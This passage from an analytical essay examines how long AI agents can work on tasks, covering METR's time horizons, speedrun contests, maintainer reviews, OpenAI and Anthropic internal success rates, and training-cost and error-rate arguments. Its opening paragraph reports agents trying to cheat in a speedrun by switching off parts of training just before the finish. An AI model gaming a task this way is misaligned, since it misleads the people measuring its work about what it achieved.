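The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the better agents' ideas good enough to include. He called one low-level change by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" but considered most of the others adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

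These results conflict less with METR's chart than they appear to. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which is in the range of the longest time horizons METR had measured by mid-2026. METR warns that such conversions are awkward when much of the budget pays for experiments. Even so, the agents hit much the same limit as on the chart, doing about as much as a person does in a few days and then stalling. The speedrun gives feedback within minutes, so slow feedback cannot explain why they ran out of ideas.

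The dollar figures are rough. If people actually spend twice as much for each 1%, every agent looks better, although METR expects the ranking of the models to stay the same. A developer may also have trained its model on this contest, which would inflate the result. METR tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant. An assistant could be worth far more than its expenditure horizon suggests, though METR notes that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it.

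METR also did not test the newest models. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, in which agents improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model after each step. Each model's score is how much of the gap it closes between a starting result and a better reference result. The table shows five of the models, with the 24-hour figures calculated from the company's raw scores.

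| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% |

Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's test, closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5, a later model from the same company. Fable 5 also made about half of its gain after the first day, so it had not stalled by then. But Prime Intellect did not compare the agents' costs with the price of human work, and its contest may leave more easy improvements to find than METR's test did. The results suggest that newer agents can work for longer before they stall, but they don't show how close agents are to the point at which people stall.

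### Freelance projects and code changes

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

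Project length explains only part of that score. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than about 11 and a half hours, and GPT-5, then among the best models, had a 50% time horizon of about three and a half hours. On a typical METR curve, a model with that horizon would succeed on about a quarter of tasks that take 11 and a half hours. The rest of the difference probably comes from the kinds of work and the stricter standard for acceptable results. An architect's client needs drawings that fit together and files that open, and few of METR's tasks require anything similar.

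The first results are a year old, so they are better evidence of the gap in 2025 than of the gap today. The index is still useful because its projects stay the same and its standard does not depend on METR's tasks. A rise from 2.5% to 25% would mean that agents had begun to complete whole commissions, even if their time horizons on software tasks had hardly grown.

Software allows a more direct comparison because automated tests and people can judge the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs, and a change counts as a success if the program then passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

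Maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and METR adjusted its result for this inconsistency. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Agents might get many more changes accepted if they could do the same. The finding is therefore about how well passing tests predicts maintainers' approval, and METR does not present it as a limit on what agents can do.

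The finding still bears on how long the short-horizon period will last. If maintainers kept rejecting half of the changes that pass the tests, even an agent that passed every test would have only half of its work accepted, and someone would have to read every change to find that half. Longer time horizons would not remove that job. Agents would have to get better at whatever the tests leave out, such as writing code that other people can maintain.

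### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long jobs

Epoch AI raised a related puzzle in 2025, when the longest AI time horizon was about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and AI could already write fluent ones, yet people still wrote their own. If AI had mastered ten-minute tasks in general, much office work should have disappeared. Epoch AI thought underuse might explain some of this, but mainly attributed it to reliability, differences between fields and the way tasks at work depend on one another.

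Chess is an extreme example of how much time horizons differ between fields. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, calculated that if METR had built its chart from chess, AI would have had a time horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. He relied on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but even if the estimate is right, it would not have shown that computers could do a day's office work. People can do only about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and software-related tasks are a smaller share.

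AI agents were weak at simple computer use. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as changing a setting or editing a file, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically took under two minutes, while the best AI succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Epoch AI expected agents to come close to mastering the benchmark by the end of that year, so it did not treat this weakness as lasting.

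Requiring a success rate above 80% shortens the horizon much further. On METR's curves at the time, moving from a 50% to an 80% success rate cut the horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes, so the task length fell to about a quarter as the odds of success quadrupled. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so if the pattern held, the horizon would shrink to about a hundredth of an hour, which is less than a minute.

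By the same rough calculation, Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon falls to about ten minutes at 99% reliability. That makes it much easier to see why a model with a horizon of two working days has not taken over two-day jobs. But METR reports no 99% horizons to check this against, and 99% may be an unfair standard, since METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. Some gave up out of boredom, or because their pay encouraged them to guess and move on.

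A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. If the 99% horizon grew as fast as the 50% horizon, it would trail by two years at METR's November doubling time and by nearly four years at a doubling time of seven months.

The way tasks at work depend on one another is harder to quantify. Epoch AI's example is an email about a possible job. To answer it, an AI would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what people said. Some of this context, such as a calendar, is easy to supply. Supplying the rest might mean recording in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems, and teaching the AI what the user cares about.

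METR's first paper tried to capture some of these differences with a "messiness" score. The score counted how many of 16 features of real work each task had, such as a changing environment or a result that a program could not fully grade. The score is useful within METR's tasks, but it cannot show how AI would do on work much messier than any of them.

Epoch AI also argues that mastering one-second tasks would not let AI automate the economy, even though any long task is in principle a series of short ones. Someone would have to split the work, give each piece the context it needs and work out which piece was at fault when the whole failed. Those jobs are themselves long and hard to score. AI Futures Project expects general planning skills to let AI do them itself, and MirrorCode supports that view for programs with a clear specification. The rejected research projects suggest that agents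 cannot yet do so when they must also decide what a good result would be.

Even so, Epoch AI did not dismiss METR's chart, and thought its doubling time was more informative than the horizon itself. Access to calendars and records could also improve in a few years. But if how firms work and what people are willing to have recorded change more slowly, short-horizon-only AI could last longer, even with much better models.

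### Whether the scores are rising

Most of these tests have produced only one set of results, so they show a gap at one date. Where researchers have measured twice, scores have risen. Evaluation designs moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in a year. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the success rate on those tasks was 23% in March 2026 and had doubled by October.

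Agents have also become much better at exploring unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the goal by trial and error. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. According to The Decoder, the same ability could help with problems like the speedrun. But a program scores every game, so these results are stronger evidence that agents can discover a well-defined goal than that they can decide for themselves what counts as success.

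There is some reason to expect slower progress on work where success is harder to define. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models work without outside tools, perhaps because companies have not trained their models for that setting. But it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it did find may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

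Repeating a test can also change what it measures. METR (2026) said in April that public contests such as the speedrun are useful because they record the progress of people and agents on the same problem over time. But once agents have contributed to the record, the next agent has fewer easy gains left to find, so its measured expenditure horizon is shorter. Starting from an older point avoids this, but newer models may then draw on solutions they saw in training. METR would need several contests, some of them new, to tell a real slowdown from a problem with few gains left.

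The expenditure horizon may eventually stop existing. It depends on agents running out of ideas sooner than people do, and METR expects that this will eventually stop being true. The two curves would then never cross, and people would not be the better buy at any budget. If that happened across all advanced AI research, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated research.

The maintainers' test could give an earlier sign. If agents pass more tests but maintainers still reject half of the passing changes, the skills the tests leave out are not improving, and people will still have to check the work. If maintainers accept a larger share with each generation of models, those skills are improving, even though no program can score them. Establishing either result would take several rounds, with the same maintainers applying the same standard to each new generation.

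## Company records of AI on real tasks

Staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hand work to AI agents every day, and the companies can use the logs to measure how often the agents succeed on tasks of different lengths, which outside testers cannot do. Nobody chose these tasks for a test, and a company can repeat the measurement every month. But staff choose different tasks to hand over as the models improve, so a change in the success rate may come from those choices as well as from the AI.

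### How OpenAI scores its agents

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026, covering January to July. They come from logs of sessions in which members of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, gave tasks to coding agents. The logs capture most of the members' use of agents.

An AI agent classified the sessions as successes or failures. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

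Leaving out unclear outcomes can make a published success rate quite inaccurate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. Counting only the clear cases gives a published rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are also likely to include many judgment tasks, so even a record of real work leans towards tasks that are easy to check.

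In November, OpenAI published a longer series with revised methods. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, it estimated that success on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. These rates count only tasks that the agents completed on their own.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is hard to reconcile with the results from October, when agents working alone still failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person a single working day or a little less. Both can be true if the intern gets a lot of direction, or if it qualifies by completing such tasks only some of the time.

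Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures come from OpenAI, except the two for technical questions and building environments, which come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
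| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

Slow feedback does not explain this pattern very well. Agents did far worse at code for serving a model than at analyzing experiments, even though the code should be easier to check, since engineers can run it and see whether it works and how fast it is. The difference may come from the size and complexity of the software that the code has to fit into, the kind of context employees pick up over months.

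### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, which it presented as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used both companies' charts to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He put the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

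He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and because agents' tools sometimes fail. He then used the link between METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizons that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which works out to about nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's.

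OpenAI's published percentages give a rough check on the 16 minutes. If success falls along the same kind of logistic curve METR uses, and the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), a curve through October's success rates of 46% and 35% reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, since this calculation omits Naam's adjustments and extends the curve far below the shortest tasks it uses. But a figure of several hours is very hard to defend, because agents that succeeded 80% of the time on four-hour tasks could not have failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

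Google's nine-minute figure deserves less weight. Naam notes that Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth. A single 80% figure also changes a lot with small differences in which tasks a company includes, how it estimates human time and what it counts as a success.

Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* both allowed for some gap, but he thinks it is much larger than either assumed. He also calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high for real research tasks.

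### Growth at 50% and at 80%

Naam's claim about growth is more important, because fast growth would soon close even a large gap. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends or *AI 2027* predicted. The same rough calculation for March and October supports him at 80% but gives a very different result at 50%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
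|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Calculated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The calculated 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's recent benchmark trend but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. The 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take about 19 months to double it. On METR's own tasks the two horizons have grown at about the same rate, but at OpenAI the 80% horizon seems to be falling further behind the 50% horizon.

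The growth of the 80% horizon is less certain than that of the 50% horizon. OpenAI publishes whole percentages, so 35% could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%. Rounding in the figures for the longer tasks alone could mean that the 80% horizon did not grow at all, or that it grew by about 70%. With the same rounding, the growth of the 50% horizon is between 2.4 and 2.9 times.

The short-horizon period could last much longer under one of these growth rates than the other. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is a little over nine doublings short of one month of work, the end point METR chose. Nine doublings would take less than four years at the rate calculated for the 50% horizon, but more than 14 years at the rate calculated for the 80% horizon. Seven months of data from one company cannot support either forecast. Which one is closer to the truth depends on why the 80% horizon has hardly moved.

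### How a changing mix of tasks can hide progress

OpenAI's researchers gave the October models different tasks than they had given the March models. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because some 15-minute tasks are much harder than others.

Suppose a company's staff give AI two kinds of 15-minute task. Routine tasks are familiar changes to familiar code, while tricky ones depend on details few people know. The numbers here are invented.

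| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on tricky tasks | 50% | 65% |
| Share of tasks that are routine | 75% | 50% |
| Overall success rate | 80% | 80% |

The model improved on both kinds of task between March and October, but the overall success rate stayed the same because the staff trusted it with more of the tricky ones. The company's 80% horizon was therefore 15 minutes in both months. If the staff had kept to March's mix of tasks, the October success rate would have been 87.5%. The 80% horizon would then have been about 35 minutes, assuming success fell with task length as steeply as in OpenAI's October figures.

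A shift in the other direction can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If the March model stays the same but the staff learn to do most tricky tasks themselves, so that 90% of what they hand over is routine, its success rate rises from 80% to 86%.

In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks to agents, which would tend to hide progress. But it also reported notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of task on which agents succeed most often. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise in success may come from which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

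Monitoring could affect long tasks the most. A person might spend hours watching a training run, mostly waiting, while an agent only has to notice when something goes wrong. If OpenAI's estimates count those hours, more monitoring would raise success on long tasks without agents improving at tasks that are long in METR's sense. It would also flatten the curve, as happened between March and October. In that case, the growth of the 50% horizon would overstate progress, and the nearly flat 80% horizon might be closer to the truth.

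Mixing very different kinds of work also makes any 80% standard hard to reach. If agents succeed only 25% of the time on a quarter of the tasks at some length, they have to succeed on about 98% of the others to reach 80% overall. Agents could then become very reliable at most of a company's work, and even take over some jobs completely, while the company's 80% horizon stayed at a few minutes because they still often failed at the rest.

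OpenAI could separate these explanations by saving a fixed sample of old tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and testing each new model on it. The sample would resemble METR's suite but consist of requests from OpenAI's own researchers. The sample would slowly go out of date as the company's work changed, but a year of results would show whether reliability on ordinary short tasks had improved.

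### Other reasons the record may understate ability

Researchers often send an agent the kind of short request they would send a colleague, leaving out a lot of detail. Some of these requests have no good answer, and failing at one makes an agent look unreliable even though a person might have failed too. If 10% of the tasks were impossible as stated, agents would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Allowing for this in the rough calculation for October raises the 80% horizon from 16 to about 26 minutes. Naam's 16 minutes already includes a correction of this kind, so correcting it again would be wrong.

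But unclear requests are also part of the job. An employee who gets one can ask what it means, remember how the team handled the last one, or look at what the sender is working on. If the agents fail because they don't do these things, their failures are a fair measure of how far they are from replacing the employee, and a benchmark with a 3,000-word task description hides the weakness. The adjustment is right for measuring what a model can do with clear instructions, but it removes information an employer would want.

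The two scales may also measure human time differently. METR's testers are new to each project, while OpenAI's researchers mostly work on programs they know. If OpenAI's estimates reflect its researchers' speed, a task that takes one of them 16 minutes might take an outside contractor much longer.

If the difference is a factor of ten, the most Naam allows for, 16 minutes becomes 2 hours 40 minutes and the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. But OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time "a human" would take. An AI agent estimating how long a task should take has no obvious reason to assume an insider's speed, so the right factor could be anywhere between one and ten. The choice of factor doesn't affect growth unless the way the estimates were made changed over the year.

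Errors in the estimated times are harder to see and probably affect the 80% horizon most. A researcher may ask for what looks like a 15-minute fix but turns out to be half a day's work. If one in ten tasks labelled as 15 minutes is like this, and agents fail most of them, the measured success rate at 15 minutes falls by close to ten percentage points, even if agents nearly always succeed on tasks that are really that short. Some tasks labelled as long are really short and easy, which raises the measured success rate on long tasks. Both errors flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR can reduce them by timing several people on a task, but no company can do that for everything its staff ask an agent to do.

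### Human help and the work that staff keep

Other features of the record make agents look better than they are. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that is corrected in the third hour has not done the whole task, because a person noticed the problem and knew how to fix it. The September series therefore partly measures how well researchers and agents work together. This criticism applies less to the November figures, which cover work that agents did on their own.

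Apparent successes can also turn out to be failures. TechRadar reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An AI agent that classifies sessions may miss some of these mistakes, especially those the researcher discovers only a week later. As Lee observes, colleagues can also disagree about whether a job was done well, and they are likely to disagree more about longer tasks.

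The largest omission from the success rates is the work that researchers never hand over to agents. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and it says that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Because people had not yet tried to delegate much of this work, the success rates give almost no evidence of how well agents would do it.

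OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models came from. According to Infobae, the specialists in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

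The interviews record the recollections of employees, who may remember their own contributions better than an AI's, and a change in one group between two models is a very short trend. But choosing ideas is a judgment task with slow feedback, and the interviews are among the few published records of AI doing such work inside a company. Several researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

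Researchers rely heavily on agents even though agents are reliable only on short tasks. In October they ran about 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once. OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research staff and asked what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. People often overstate what they would sacrifice in a hypothetical choice, and these respondents work for a company that sells the product.

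Even so, an agent that fails half of its two-hour tasks could be worth having. A researcher who can recognise a failure in ten minutes loses little by trying, and can start several attempts at once. Someone has to choose the tasks, check the results and fit them into a larger project. This division of labour defines the short-horizon period, and it seems to be very productive at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic measures

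Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's own research in August 2026. According to Infobae, this means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without any supervision. The company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share led by Claude at under 1% in February, and noted that Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic does not report success by task length for this research.

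A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much faster than the slow growth Naam found at OpenAI, but the two measures could differ this much even if the companies' models were equally good. An agent that does most of a task and needs one correction can count as leading it, while OpenAI's November measure would not count that task as done by the agent alone. A small improvement in models can also raise this kind of share sharply when many tasks are just short of counting. If the easiest quarter of research tasks were all about equally hard, one good model could take over all of them within months, and the share might then stall until models could do the rest.

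Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI. METR recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore have no monthly series from Anthropic to compare with OpenAI's.

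Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 gives success rates by task length for samples of customers' sessions from November 2025, most of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude read the sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the task had succeeded. Success fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours for businesses that connect their software directly to the model, and at about 19 hours for people who use the chat service.

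The difference between those two figures illustrates what human help can do. A person in a chat can split a large job into pieces and check and correct each answer before going on, so a 19-hour task becomes a series of short ones that the person coordinates. Automated business software usually sends the whole request at once. People also bring the model tasks they expect it to do well, which raises both figures.

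Even the 3.5 hours is longer than the two to three hours METR measured for Sonnet 4.5, whereas Naam's argument implies that horizons on real work should be far shorter than on the benchmark. Part of the explanation may be that Claude judged its own work, usually without knowing what the customer did with the result. Another part is that Anthropic's comparison uses a 50% success rate. OpenAI's calculated horizon at 50%, a little over two hours, is also much closer to the benchmark than its 16 minutes at 80%.

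## Arguments from training about long tasks

The main reasons to expect AI to stall on long tasks come from how developers train it. Feedback on long work may arrive too slowly to train on. Small errors may add up until a long task almost always fails. Long work may also need abilities that current models lack, such as learning on the job. Any of these could stop time horizons from growing, or only make each doubling take longer. Slower growth would still end the short-horizon period, though perhaps years later.

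### The price of slow feedback

In her 2020 report, Cotra approximated the computation needed to train a model as a product:

training computation = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the computation needed for one useful unit of feedback. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. K and α are constants, and K P^α is the number of units of feedback the whole training run requires.

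Cotra used the formula to estimate the cost of a small model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the video game example |
|---|---|---|
| F | computation per subjective second | 10¹¹ FLOP |
| H | subjective seconds per unit of feedback | 3,600 (one hour of play) |
| P | parameters | about 3 × 10⁹ |
| K P^α | units of feedback needed | 1,700 × P^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ |

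Their product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. The model would have to play for the equivalent of about seven million years.

Training cost rises in proportion to the horizon H, the time a model must wait for useful feedback. For a model that Cotra placed somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, training would cost $200,000 if feedback came every 3.6 seconds and about $33 billion if it came only at the end of a 167-hour working month.

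The formula was an assumption with little evidence behind it until Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested it on a toy problem in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct label, and varied how many recent actions the training method credited for each reward, from 1 to 256. Only the latest action had earned the reward, so crediting earlier ones added noise, and the network needed more examples to average it out.

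The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was a + b × h, where h is the horizon and a is the difficulty of recognising digits, which doesn't depend on the horizon. If a is 100 and b is 1, to use invented numbers, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 1,000 raises the number of examples from 101 to 1,100, which is about 11 times as many instead of 1,000 times. Lengthening it again from 1,000 to a million multiplies the number by about 900. Cotra's formula therefore overestimates how much more training moderately long horizons need, and is about right for very long ones.

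Hilton and colleagues also found that a longer horizon increased the amount of training needed mostly by a constant factor and did not change how the best model size grew with the training budget. Longer horizons would therefore require more training without making it progressively less worthwhile to scale up models. They regard their exact numbers as uncertain, and their toy problem leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard, since each digit is independent of the last, every reward is immediate and the network has nothing to explore. An agent that gets a single reward at the end of a month must first stumble on a way to earn it.

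*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* reports a more serious failure in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts without making any of its own. Many methods levelled off well below the best possible performance even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and the paper identifies long horizons as the main cause. Offline learning matters because a firm's records of past product launches are a fixed collection of this kind. The result resembles a plateau, but the failure belongs to particular training methods, and the paper's remedy is to shorten the horizon.

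Companies mostly train their models on fresh attempts at tasks, and the returns from this kind of training look more predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found rules in two game environments that accurately predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger. The study did not examine horizon length, but it suggests that developers may be able to estimate what an improvement will cost before paying for it.

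### Whether skill on short tasks carries over

Slow feedback would matter much less if a model learned most of what it needs from short tasks. Cotra gave reasons to think it might. A model that learns to add numbers with a few digits may find the general rule and then add numbers of any length. Long-horizon skills may also be simple. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 played at a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, in a game that lasts about twenty, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

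Cotra also calculated how much the expense of training depends on how well skill carries over from short tasks to long ones. Suppose that a share q of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. If most skill carries over and q is 80%, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training is about 150,000 times more expensive under her formula. She did not know which case was closer to the truth.

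Later experiments give mixed evidence. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) learned four-step workflows perfectly, but then completed only 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. A model that gets 20 out of 20 on four-step tasks probably has a true success rate of at least 86%. Even at 86%, it would complete two such tasks in a row about 15 times in 20 (74%). Accumulated errors therefore can't explain the drop, and the longer tasks must have required something that the four-step ones did not teach.

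Once the researchers trained the same model on tasks of the right length, it completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 17 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. They did not test how a larger model carries skill from short tasks to long ones, so the failure may be limited to small models. Training on longer tasks has also worked in other settings. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent trained for tasks that exceed the usual limits on time and text. It did much better than comparable agents on very long tasks and also improved on other coding work.

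Long training tasks are expensive to collect, so *h1* (2025) builds them by chaining short problems together. It rewards the model only for the final result and lengthens the chains as training goes on. The model improved on long problems, including kinds it had not been trained on. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) draws on the digit experiment to argue for a similar approach, in which an agent's training tasks get longer as it improves.

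These results weaken the claim that a developer has to bear the full expense of training at every long horizon, since a model can start on cheap short tasks and move up to longer ones. But at every length, a program could still check the final result. The steps in a chain of short problems are also set in advance, whereas someone launching a product has to work out what the steps are. The rise in METR's time horizons doesn't settle how much skill carries over from short tasks to long ones either, because AI companies publish little about how long their training tasks are.

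### How small errors limit long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be unreliable on long tasks, because it has many opportunities to make one. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent fails each step with probability ε, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of failure per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps.

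Solving for the number of steps at which the chance of success equals q gives

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

When ε is small, the number of steps the agent can complete is approximately inversely proportional to its error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can do.

| Chance of failure per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
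|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 89 | 4 |

If the error rate halves every seven months, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double every seven months. More generally, task length grows exponentially when the error rate shrinks by a constant proportion each period. The score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.75% over the whole table. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to explain how progress can look slow on short questions while task lengths grow exponentially.

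*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's errors typically shrink as a power of the computation used to train it, so they fall exponentially if computation grows exponentially. On this account, the trend on METR's chart is exponential because errors accumulate over long tasks, although that accumulation is often used to argue that AI will struggle with them.

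However, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much. The two estimates probably measure error differently.

Even the lower estimate of the computation needed is hard to reconcile with METR's trend. Doubling time horizons every seven months would require training computation to grow about 2,000-fold a year, which nobody could sustain. If Fogelson and colleagues are roughly right, larger models cannot account for most of the growth in time horizons. Something else must have reduced errors with much less computation, and reinforcement learning on agent tasks is the obvious candidate. If those gains ran out and effective computation grew tenfold a year, the time horizon would still double, but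 only about every two years.

The formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. But agents can notice a failed test and fix the problem, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that real models do not have a constant error rate and may correct their own mistakes. An agent that repairs half of its errors has the same horizon as one that makes half as many and repairs none.

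### The dispute over failure rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation for why an agent that can do one eight-hour task and then another might fail at a 16-hour task. He found that METR's original data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's success rate would then have a half-life. If it had a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, it would have only a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

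If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The human testers did not fit a constant rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, but warned that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

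In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the idea that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The parameter s sets the agent's overall level, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37.

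The next table shows what each value implies when the 50% horizon is the same.

| Failure rate | Success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon | Success on a task ten times as long | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 25% | 0.1% | about 14 minutes |
| Falling, as Ord describes for AI (k = 0.6) | 35% | 6% | about 50 seconds |
| Falling, as Ord describes for people (k = 0.37) | 41% | 20% | under a second |

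The last entry is absurd, because people reliably do many things that take longer than a second, and this is a good reason not to trust any of these curves far from the middle. Ord points out that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, and that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that the 99% horizon, which a lot of useful work requires, is deeply uncertain.

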